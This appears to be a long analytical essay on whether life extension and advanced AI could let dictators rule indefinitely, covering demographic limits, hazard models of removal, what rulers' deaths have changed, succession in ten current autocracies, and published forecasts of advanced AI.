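#### Olshansky's case against radical life extension

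The best-known sceptic is S. Jay Olshansky, who studies the demography of ageing. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), he and three colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight of the countries where people live longest. Life expectancy had risen by about three years a decade for much of the twentieth century, but the increase had slowed in almost all of these places since 1990. They concluded that, unless medicine can slow ageing itself, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to live to 100.

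Gompertz's law helps explain the slowdown. Saving a child from infection can add 70 years to a life, but rich countries have already prevented most early deaths. Halving the death rate at every adult age would only give each person the risk of someone eight years younger, so life expectancy would rise by no more than eight years.

Critics reply that people have repeatedly passed the limits demographers announced. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about two and a half years a decade since 1840. Olshansky himself argued in 1990 that life expectancy at birth was unlikely to exceed 85, a level Hong Kong has since roughly reached. But this is better evidence against a fixed ceiling than against a slowdown, and no one on record has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

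Biologists' stronger objection is that Olshansky's data come from a world without drugs against ageing. Bowhead whales can live for about 200 years, so mammals can age far more slowly than people do. Olshansky largely accepts this and supports research on slowing ageing. He disagrees with the optimists mainly about whether anyone should forecast large gains from treatments that have not yet worked in people. AI may shorten the search for such treatments, but present evidence gives little reason to expect proof within five or ten years that one of them greatly extends human life.

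In 2000 Olshansky bet the biologist Steven Austad that nobody then alive would reach 150 by 2150. Each put $150 into a fund for the winner's descendants. Austad could win without any of today's elderly rulers benefiting, because the person who reached 150 might have been a child in 2000, with decades to wait for life-extending medicine.

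## How long a ruler who did not age would last

If medicine stopped a ruler from ageing, his colleagues, his people or a foreign army could still remove him. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks such a tyrant might rule almost indefinitely. Anders Sandberg, who studied long-term risks at Oxford University, calculated that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer. They disagree mainly about how often anyone removes a ruler who is firmly in control.

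### Caplan's argument about succession

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian regime, one that tries to control every important part of people's lives, could become permanent. He worries much less about ordinary autocracies. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, and he asks in extracts published on Econlib (2005) whether that was inevitable or lucky.

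Caplan thinks the weak point of totalitarian states was their rulers' successors. These states are bad at inventing things, so they fall behind freer countries in wealth and weapons. To keep up, they have to let their future leaders learn about the outside world, which weakens those leaders' faith in the system. Eventually one of them takes over and changes it, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. A ruler who never died would never hand over power to such a person. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". He thinks the great political danger is movement towards a world government, because it would leave no freer countries to compete with.

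In a May 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, Caplan gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling the Soviet Union if Stalin's life-extension research had worked. Stalin's terror had dealt with rivals at home, and nuclear weapons would have deterred invaders. Of the totalitarian rulers he had listed, Caplan could think of only one who lost power before he died, Pol Pot of Cambodia. But the list also included Hitler, who killed himself when Soviet troops were a few streets away.

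Stalin had been dead for 65 years at the time of the interview. To have an 80% chance of ruling through those years, he would have needed a risk of removal of about 0.34% a year. The historical record is too short to confirm a risk that low. Stalin, Mao, Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il held power for about 114 years between them, and nobody removed any of them. Even if their true risk had been 2.6% a year, there would have been a 5% chance that all four avoided removal, and an ageless Stalin would have had only about an 18% chance of still ruling in 2018. These four men are also famous partly because they lasted, so their record understates the risk to rulers like them.

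### Where the four years come from

Sandberg gave his figure in the next episode of the same podcast, which Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He had taken a political scientists' database of leaders, picked out the most authoritarian ones, and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model. A hazard rate is the chance per year that a ruler who is still in office dies or loses power. In its simplest form, with age as the only other factor, the model is:

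hazard = baseline for his years in power × e^(β × age)

The baseline risk can change with time in power, and β measures how much each extra year of age multiplies that risk. The model can separate the effects of age and time in power because some rulers take power at 35 and others at 65. Sandberg used the estimated effect of age to calculate how long rulers would last without it. The average rose by four years, from about 12 to about 16.

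He found that the risk is high at first, falls as the ruler gets rid of his competitors, stays fairly low, and then climbs slowly, partly because of age. He thinks few dictators die at home in bed and most are removed by the powerful people around them.

Sandberg called this "a little statistical model" he had been playing around with. He did not name the database, say how many rulers it covered or give a margin of error, so four years is a rough estimate. People have since repeated the figure with more confidence. In the online discussion *Forever Leaders*, one commenter cites it as data showing that death is not usually what limits a dictator's rule.

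Another commenter there replies that the variation between rulers matters more than the average. A ruler assassinated within weeks gains nothing from not ageing, but a ruler like Stalin might gain a great deal. The average gain would also be four years if 98 rulers in 100 gained nothing and the other two gained 200 years each. No database can rule this out, because no ruler has lived long enough to show it.

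Caplan made a similar point when Wiblin told him about Sandberg's result. He did not think the result applied to "real hardcore totalitarian" rulers. Such a ruler may fall before gaining complete control, he said, but is probably safe once people expect to die for even slight criticism.

### Rulers who have already lasted twenty years

There is a simple way to see how much an entrenched ruler would gain. If the yearly risk of removal is constant, then:

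average time left without ageing = average time left now / share of exits that ageing does not cause

Sandberg's rise from 12 years to 16 would mean that ageing causes about a quarter of exits among dictators in general. Rulers who have held power for at least 20 years would gain more, since death is their most common exit. For the personalist rulers among them, Frantz told Meduza, revolt comes second. The table applies the formula to the 2022 figures from Kendall-Taylor and Frantz:

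| | Share of exits | Ten more years would become |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators in general, from Sandberg's figures | 25% through ageing | 13 |
| In power for 20 years or more | 31% through death in office | 14 |
| The same, personalist rulers only | 40% through death in office | 17 |
| The same, personalist rulers aged 65 or more | 50% through death in office | 20 |

An average over all dictators therefore understates how much life extension would help the rulers most likely to get it. But even in the last row, their remaining time in power only doubles.

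Deaths in office are an imperfect measure of how often ageing ends a ruler's time in power, because they can include deaths that ageing did not cause and exclude removals to which it may have contributed. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* (2019) lists how dictators in several dozen countries lost power, and Algeria has an example of each error. Houari Boumediene died in office at about 50 of a rare blood disease, which might have killed him even if he had not been ageing. Abdelaziz Bouteflika counts as a removal because he resigned at 82 after protests and pressure from the army, but a stroke had visibly disabled him for years.

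### If the other dangers shrink too

Let k be the yearly risk that someone removes a ruler who does not age. If k never changes, his average time in power is 1/k, and his chance of lasting t years is:

e^(−kt)

An ageless ruler with a 5% risk of being removed from power each year would last 20 years on average and have a 0.7% chance of lasting a century. With a 0.5% risk, he would last 200 years on average and have a 61% chance of lasting a century. The table compares him with the 73-year-old from the earlier examples, who ages normally. It excludes accidents and infections, which could still kill an ageless ruler.

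| Yearly risk of removal | Average years left if he ages | Average years left if he does not | Ageless ruler's chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 11.1 | 50 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 12.5 | 200 | 61% |

Suppose a ruler's risk of removal starts at 5% a year. Cutting it to 0.5% adds less than four years to his rule if he ages, because he will soon die anyway. Stopping his ageing while the risk of removal stays at 5% adds 11 years. Doing both adds about 190. Much of the disagreement between Caplan and Sandberg is about which row of the table a ruler belongs in. Sandberg's average of 16 years without ageing implies a risk of about 6% a year, while Caplan's guess about Stalin implies a risk lower than the one in the bottom row.

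AI might help rulers stay in power longer. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, argues that totalitarian regimes have ended through competition from other states, resistance at home, and failures of succession. Advanced AI could weaken all three, it argues, through better weapons, closer surveillance, and either longer life for the ruler or a system that pursues his goals after he dies. Even so, it puts the chance of a totalitarian regime locking itself in over roughly the next century at below 1%. It also cites Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though both figures are little more than guesses.

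A constant risk of 0.5% is a strong assumption, because over 200 years it would have to hold through wars, economic collapses and inventions that nobody has thought of. A ruler who has been safe for 20 years has shown only that he can handle the dangers of those 20 years.

His regime would also gain less than he would. The man of 73 with a 5% yearly risk of removal also has a yearly risk of dying that averages about 6% over the rest of his rule. The earlier figures suggest that the regime ends within about a year after 57% of removals but only 13% of natural deaths, which gives it a 3.7% chance of collapse each year. If he stopped ageing, his expected time in power would more than double, but the regime's yearly risk would fall by only about a fifth, to 2.9%, because most of that risk comes from his removal. This estimate leaves out the danger of a successor's first years, when by Sandberg's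 account rulers fall most often, so the regime would probably gain somewhat more. A highly personalised dictatorship would also gain more.

### What rulers' deaths have changed

A regime that survives its ruler's death may still govern very differently. Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Before the end of the month, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and in early April they dropped the case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. Caplan points out that anyone who had proposed such changes while Stalin was alive would have been shot. In China, Mao's successors arrested his widow and three of her allies less than a month after he died, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping was moving the economy towards the market.

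The Communist Party stayed in power in both countries. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz would count each as a regime that survived, while Caplan counts each as a tyranny that softened, and both descriptions are accurate. But a ruler's death does not always bring relief. Frantz told Meduza that repression in North Korea seems to have got worse after Kim Jong Il died. She also said that if Vladimir Putin died during the war in Ukraine, she would expect his successor to continue it.

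#### Deaths and economic growth

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth. They looked only at leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of those deaths had little to do with the economy. Comparing growth before and after every change of leader would be misleading, because the economy affects who stays in office. Coups, for example, are less likely when growth is good (*National Leadership and Economic Growth*).

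Jones and Olken found 57 usable cases of a leader's death between 1945 and 2000. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The variance of the changes in growth was 31% higher than normal, whereas it should have been no higher if leaders did not matter. Jones and Olken calculate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and 2.1 points in an autocracy. In democracies, a leader's death had no detectable effect. The effect was strongest for autocrats without a party or legislature to restrain them.

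Growth rose sharply after some of the deaths. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year. But growth got worse after other deaths, and the average change across all 57 was almost exactly zero. In a 2004 draft, Jones and Olken wrote that growth appeared to improve after autocrats died. In the 2005 version, the improvement was 0.4 percentage points, and they could not distinguish it statistically from the small decline after democratic leaders died. Neither the ruler's age nor his years in office predicted whether growth would improve, so these data give no sign that old or long-serving rulers do more economic harm than others.

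These results suggest that a ruler's death brings in a successor who may be better or worse, as if drawn at random. If rulers did not age, a country would keep the one it had, good or bad, for longer. Suppose a ruler is one standard deviation worse than average and faces a 5% risk of removal each year. If he is 73 and ages normally, the country will be about 17% poorer by the end of his expected time in power than under an average ruler. If he does not age, his expected time in power is longer, and the country will be about a third poorer by the end of it. A ruler who was better than average by the same amount would do roughly as much good. But the estimates describe leaders as a group, and *Leader Value Added* cautions that they tell us little about any particular leader.

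#### Assassinations and democracy

Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) examines whether killing a leader changes a country's institutions. In his university lecture *Leaders*, Olken presents the two papers as natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is in power. In an assassination attempt, the chance element is whether the bullet or bomb kills its target. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies after a successful attempt than after a failed one.

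Part of that gap may come from the failed attempts, if rulers who survive them strengthen their control. Assassinations are also a poor guide to natural deaths, which elites can often see coming. Natural deaths seldom lead to democracy, so if rulers stopped dying of old age, the world would probably lose few democratic transitions directly. It would lose more changes like those after the deaths of Stalin and Mao, when the same party stayed in power but treated people less badly.

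### How officials would respond

The calculations so far use a fixed risk of removal, but that risk depends on what the ruler's officials do, and they would behave differently if he did not age.

Suppose a deputy who hopes to rule has 20 working years left. If the ruler is 73, ages normally and has a 5% yearly risk of removal, there is a 93% chance that the top job will fall vacant in that time. The chance drops to 63% if the ruler does not age, and to about 10% if he has also cut the yearly risk of removal to 0.5%. In a passage that Econlib quotes, a critic of longer life worries that late retirement would clog "the promotional ladders" for the young. An engineer blocked in this way could move to another firm, but a deputy can only wait or plot. Sandberg expected the men around a dictator to "get fed up on waiting". If he is right, a ruler who stopped ageing would find it harder to keep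 the risk of removal at 0.5%. Taking the treatment too might make the deputy more patient, but it would do the same for all his rivals for the job.

Other officials would have more to lose by plotting, because a ruler who does not age can promise them rewards that last longer. Suppose an official's post is worth 1 a year to him, he discounts future income at 5% a year, and he will lose the post when the ruler goes. Its total value to him is:

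1 / (0.05 + yearly chance of losing the post)

Under the ruler of 73, who has an 11% yearly chance of leaving office by death or removal, an official's post is worth about 6. If the ruler stops ageing, the chance falls to 5% and the post is worth 10. But if he also dismisses a tenth of his officials every year, the post's value rises only from about 4 to 5 when he stops ageing. Long life makes a ruler's promises worth more only if his officials trust him to keep them, and he would have many more years to change his mind.

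The ruler could strengthen his hold on power by controlling the medicine. If people needed repeated doses, officials would have a powerful reason to stay loyal, because any who fell out of favour would start ageing again. But a plotter could also attract supporters by promising doses to everyone who joined him.

Enemies who can wait for a ruler to die have less reason to kill him. Assassination would shorten the rule of the ageing man of 73 by about nine years on average, compared with 20 years for an ageless ruler, or 200 if nothing else was likely to remove him. Exiles, the relatives of his victims and hostile governments could no longer expect to outlive him, and some would try to kill him. About one in five of the assassination attempts that Jones and Olken counted succeeded. An ageless ruler who faced one such attempt every ten years would therefore have a 2% yearly risk of assassination,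 and would last 50 years on average if nothing else removed him. A well-guarded ruler might last longer, since the one-in-five figure includes attempts on leaders who walked among crowds with hardly any protection.

### The case against withholding treatment

Some people think the danger of undying tyrants is a reason not to develop life extension. Econlib also quotes a broader version of this objection, that longer life is good for each person who gets it but may be bad for society, because societies need one generation to replace another.

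*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article on the life-extension site Lifespan.io, presents a thought experiment about a slow disease that everybody has from birth and that always kills. Few people would refuse to develop a cure just to ensure that one dictator died, even if they lived under him. The article argues that ageing is such a disease. It adds that waiting for a tyrant to die is an unreliable way to end a tyranny, because he has decades to arrange for an heir.

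The death tolls support the first part of this argument. Sandberg put deaths from age-related conditions at 100,000 a day, or about 36 million a year. According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and perhaps more than 100 million. Ageing kills 100 million people in about three years. A person could still reject the treatment if he thought it made a permanent tyranny likely enough, since the number of victims would have no obvious limit. But he would have to think the risk much higher than most people who have studied it do, or care a great deal about people who will live thousands of years from now.

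The article is less convincing when it argues that tyrants seldom last. It lists rulers who came to a bad end, such as Mussolini and Ceaușescu, and adds that Stalin and Fidel Castro would probably not have escaped assassins forever. A list of rulers who fell does not show how often rulers fall, and this one includes Rasputin, who was not a ruler. The article also relies on the spread of democracy over the past 200 years, but 80,000 Hours notes that the world has become slightly less democratic over the past 20.

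Sandberg himself suggested that nobody should hold the same job for more than a century. He thought that life extension might do more harm in universities than in dictatorships, since a professor who never aged could keep his post for ever. Such a term limit could work for professors but, as a commenter on *Forever Leaders* objects, a dictator is by definition someone who can ignore it. China's parliament abolished the president's two-term limit in March 2018, two months before Sandberg's interview appeared. Term limits have held in some autocracies, such as Mexico and Tanzania, because other powerful people in the ruling party gained from enforcing them. Rulers who have already subdued their parties would face no such pressure, and life extension would help them most.

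Banning the research would not reliably stop such a ruler either, because he could continue it in secret with his own laboratories and doctors. A ban would be easiest to enforce in countries with independent courts and a free press.

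## Which coming successions could meet advanced AI

A ruler who wants to use advanced AI has to be alive and in office when it arrives. Several of the longest-serving autocrats are over 80, so it would have to arrive soon for them to use it.

The table lists ten rulers, oldest first, with their ages and full years in power as of early December 2026. The last column shows roughly how long an American man of the same age can expect to live, according to the US Social Security Administration's life table. The succession entries for Russia, China and North Korea are based on reports published in late 2026. The other seven describe arrangements at the start of 2026 and may be out of date.

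| Ruler | Age | Years in power | Succession arrangements | Average years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Biya, Cameroon | 93 | 44 | Senate president acts until an election | 3 |
| King Salman, Saudi Arabia | 90 | 11 | His son Mohammed is crown prince and prime minister | 4 |
| Teodoro Obiang, Equatorial Guinea | 84 | 47 | His son is vice president | 6 |
| Yoweri Museveni, Uganda | 82 | 40 | No declared heir, but his son commands the army | 7 |
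| Isaias Afwerki, Eritrea | 80 | 35 | No known heir, and no constitution in force | 8 |
| Vladimir Putin, Russia | 74 | 26 | Prime minister acts until an election | 12 |
| Emomali Rahmon, Tajikistan | 74 | 34 | His son chairs the upper house and would act as president | 12 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 73 | 14 | No heir | 12 |
| Alexander Lukashenko, Belarus | 72 | 32 | Upper house chair acts until an election | 13 |
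| Kim Jong Un, North Korea | 42 | 14 | Daughter apparently chosen, but not announced | 36 |

If their death rates double every eight years from 3% at 73, as in the earlier examples, three or four of the ten will die of natural causes within six years. After 24 years, probably only one will still be alive, most likely Kim.

These rulers differ from the millions of ordinary men whose death rates a life table averages. Chetty and colleagues found in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States* (2016) that at age 40 the richest 1% of American men could expect to live about 15 years longer than the poorest 1%. If good care gave a ruler of 73 the death rate of an average man of 65, he could expect to live 18 more years instead of 13. But a ruler who frightens people may get worse care than his money could buy. After Stalin's final stroke, his guards waited for hours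 before they dared to enter his room, and some of the country's best doctors were in prison. A life table also leaves out most of the danger from a ruler's enemies, such as the air strike that killed Ali Khamenei in 2026, when he was 86.

### Russia's younger loyalists

If Putin dies or cannot serve, the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, becomes acting president, and Russia must hold an election within three months. Periodista Digital's *Así se preparan los megamillonarios de Rusia para un futuro sin Putin* (2026) reports no public evidence that Putin plans to leave and no clear sign that Mishustin wants his job. OSW's *The Kremlin’s Loyal Praetorians* (2026) describes Russia's state institutions as largely a façade for a system that runs on personal ties, so the acting president might not decide what happens next.

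Petrov (2026), in *There's a New Generation Rising in the Kremlin*, argues that since 2024 Putin has been replacing ageing associates with younger men he trusts. Gândul's *Cei 13 loialiști*, a fuller account of the same analysis, reports that Petrov calls them "functional vice-presidents" and expects them to run daily business while Putin stays in charge beyond 2030. Petrov compares this group of men to an autopilot, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Putin plans to give an AI any part in the succession.

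Petrov's research centre follows 13 of these figures and scores them on their closeness to Putin and on five kinds of resource, including money and security forces. Over ten months in 2026, Mishustin's score fell the most, by 1.9 points from 46, after a reshuffle in October weakened him. Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official, lost 1.0 from 43. Igor Krasnov gained the most, rising 1.5 points from 19. The changes are small and the scores are a matter of judgement, but they fit a ruler who worries about the crown prince problem and so takes power from the strongest men and gives some to men who are still weak. The civilian defence minister is the only one of the 13 who heads a major security agency.

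Officials are preparing too. Pertsev (2025), in *In Russia, Power Horizontals Are Paving the Way for a Power Transition*, describes how officials who once relied on Putin to settle their disputes have begun to deal with one another directly. Pertsev thought Kiriyenko could one day offer himself as a successor who was already in touch with every group. Kiriyenko has since lost influence, which suggests that being an obvious candidate is risky. *Russia Tomorrow*, an Atlantic Council report, cites Kremlin insiders who say that Putin is not ready to name an heir, least of all from one of the big clans.

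Analysts disagree about what Putin's death would do. A post on Khodorkovsky's blog, *what ends putin*, summarises a report from Petrov's own research centre, which concludes that Putin's death or incapacity is the only event that would by itself bring down the system. Petrov is less certain and thinks the regime's technocrats could keep it going without depending on one man. The historical record favours Petrov, since 78% of highly personalised dictatorships survived the ruler's death. But Putin has yet to replace the old men who run the security agencies and big corporations, which Petrov considers the hardest part of the generational change. If Putin dies halfway through that change, his successor will have to deal with rivals from both generations.

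### China without an heir

Xi, who will be 74 in autumn 2027, is preparing for a fourth term as party leader, which the Communist Party would confirm at its congress that season. The term would run until 2032, bringing him to 20 years in power. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín* (2026) reports that he has no successor in sight and that his purges have cut the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, to two members. If the president dies, the constitution makes the vice president head of state, but the party leader holds the real power, and the party's Central Committee would have to choose a new leader.

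Deng Yuwen, a Chinese writer whose article appears in Fakti.bg's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*, thinks an heir is unlikely to emerge before the congress. Meanwhile, the party is promoting younger officials. By October 2026, most new provincial party secretaries were men born in the 1960s, while officials born in the 1970s were taking over as governors. Observers singled out Zhu Junmin, born in 1972, when he became acting mayor of Shanghai in September, but Deng doubts that one promotion is evidence of a plan.

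By 2032 Zhu and others his age will be about 60. If Xi wants an heir who can expect a long reign, he may find them too old by the time he is ready to choose. Waiting makes it harder for anyone to build a following against him. But if he died suddenly in 2027 without having chosen an heir, the Central Committee would have to find a leader from an elite he has thinned out, with very few senior generals left to help keep order.

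### North Korea's 13-year-old candidate

Kim Jong Un seems to have started much earlier. His daughter Ju Ae, whom South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) believes to be about 13, first appeared in public at a missile launch in 2022. According to IBTimes Australia's *Kim Jong Un's Daughter Ju Ae Emerges as North Korea's Likely Heir*, the NIS told lawmakers in February 2026 that she was being internally appointed as successor, and in September that Kim had effectively designated her. By then she had made more than 30 official appearances that year, and state media had shown her firing a pistol and driving a tank.

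According to OhmyNews, the agency added in late October that about 60% of Ju Ae's public activity was military and that she posed for commemorative photographs only at military events. It thinks the regime is trying to get people used to her gradually. The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026) reports the agency's latest view, from 4 December, that Kim appears to have a younger child as well. The agency is also checking whether Ju Ae has an older brother, but does not believe that any such brother is in a position to succeed.

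All this is inference by outsiders. North Korea has never confirmed her name or age. Outlook India's *Kim Ju Ae* notes that she has no formal post in the party or the army. Defectors disagree about whether officials in such a patriarchal system would accept a woman, and some South Korean lawmakers think it is too soon to call her the heir.

Ju Ae fits Tullock's idea of a safe heir, since she is young enough to wait and too young to lead a coup. The danger is that her father, Kim Jong Un, dies or loses power before she is ready to rule. If he had an average man's death rate, he would have about a 2% chance of dying before she is 20 and about an 8% chance before she is 30, but he smokes and is very overweight, so his risk is probably higher. Adding a 5% yearly risk of removal to the average death rate would leave him about a 39% chance of still ruling when she is 30. An heir of 16 or 17 would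 need a regent, who would have a strong interest in deciding what Kim had wanted.

### What the AI forecasts measure

Published forecasts for advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they predict different things. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project expected an automated coder around the end of this decade. An automated coder is an AI that can do all the programming work of a leading AI company. Such a system might speed up research of every kind, but it would not necessarily be able to govern a province or run a clinical trial.

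In late July 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would be announced on Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, and their median answer was October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a long conversation test against expert judges, answer exam questions, write programs, and assemble a model car from the instructions.

The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), but people often quote the date without its condition, which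 makes the forecast sound more confident than it is. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will start within ten years.

### The chance that a ruler is still there

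The chance that a ruler is in office when a given capability arrives is:

sum over all years t of: (chance it arrives in year t) × (chance he has not died by then) × (chance nobody has removed him by then)

Two fixed yearly rates approximate the early and late forecasts for general AI, though the forecasts themselves do not use the same chance every year. For the early forecast, an 11% chance of arrival in each year that general AI has not already arrived gives an even chance by late 2032, as on Metaculus. For the late forecast, a yearly chance of 2.1% gives a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and 79% by 2100, close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect.

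A ruler aged 73, as Xi is, might face a 3% yearly risk of death that doubles every eight years and a 5% yearly risk of removal. He would then have a 92% chance of still being in office after one year. If AI has an 11% chance of arriving in that year, the chance that it arrives while he is in office is 11% × 92%, or 10.1%. In the second year, the chance of arrival falls to 9.8%, because AI may already have come, and his chance of still being in office falls to 85%, which adds 8.3%. The third year adds 6.7%, and the total over all years is 52%.

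The next table repeats the calculation for a ruler of 42, Kim's age, and for a lower risk of removal. The last two columns show the chance that he is still in office eight years after general AI arrives, the time the earlier example allowed for trials and review of an anti-ageing drug.

| Ruler's age and yearly risk of removal | In office at arrival, early forecast | Late forecast | Also eight years later, early forecast | Late forecast |
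|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73, 5% | 52% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| 73, 1% | 64% | 21% | 33% | 9% |
| 42, 5% | 66% | 25% | 42% | 15% |
| 42, 1% | 88% | 45% | 77% | 35% |

The choice of forecast matters more than the ruler's age. Even a 42-year-old ruler with a 5% risk of removal does worse under the late forecast than a 73-year-old does under the early one. The risk of removal also matters a great deal for the younger ruler, because he has many years in which someone could overthrow him.

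It is hard to know which removal rate to use. The Week's *The men who could succeed Vladimir Putin* cites a 2024 RFE/RL survey of more than 40 Russia experts, in which 40% expected Putin to rule until he died, 23% expected a palace coup, and only 3% thought he would ever leave voluntarily. These figures show how many experts chose each outcome, not how likely they thought it was. If forty experts had each thought a coup somewhat less likely than death, they would all have chosen death. Treating the figures as the relative likelihoods of a coup and a natural death would give a man of 73 a removal risk of just under 4% a year.

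The arrival of advanced AI and the fate of the ruler may also be related, though the calculation treats them as independent. A government close to building advanced AI might become a target for its rivals, and AI would presumably become useful to the ruler or his enemies before it met any formal definition of advanced AI.

### Different uses, different dates

Synthetic video and voice cloning already exist, so any of the ten deaths could involve a faked message, whichever forecast is right. A ruler today could also leave behind a model of himself or a set of directives held by an AI, though neither would be reliable yet.

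Life extension and brain emulation are much further away, because both would need more breakthroughs and years of testing even after general AI arrived. Forethought expects AI-driven progress to bring many such technologies in quick succession, including an end to biological ageing. If so, the eight-year estimate may be too long, though it may also be too short because it covers only the trials and leaves out any time needed to develop the drug after AI arrives. An 80-year-old ruler is unlikely to benefit from either technology unless nearly all of the optimists' predictions are right.

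Limited access to advanced AI could cause further delay. Of the ten states, only China trains models close to the best in the world. Russian companies build their own models, but these lag behind. Saudi Arabia can buy chips and expertise. The other governments would mostly have to rent a foreign system or download one that its developer had made public.

A rented model would be a poor place to keep a ruler's last instructions, because the company running it could read the questions, change the model or cut off the service. A downloaded model avoids those problems, although his engineers would still have to check it for hidden loyalties. The best systems may become available to download only after a few years, or never. Under the early forecast, if the 73-year-old ruler gets general AI three years after it first appears, his chance of still being in office to use it falls from 52% to 38%.
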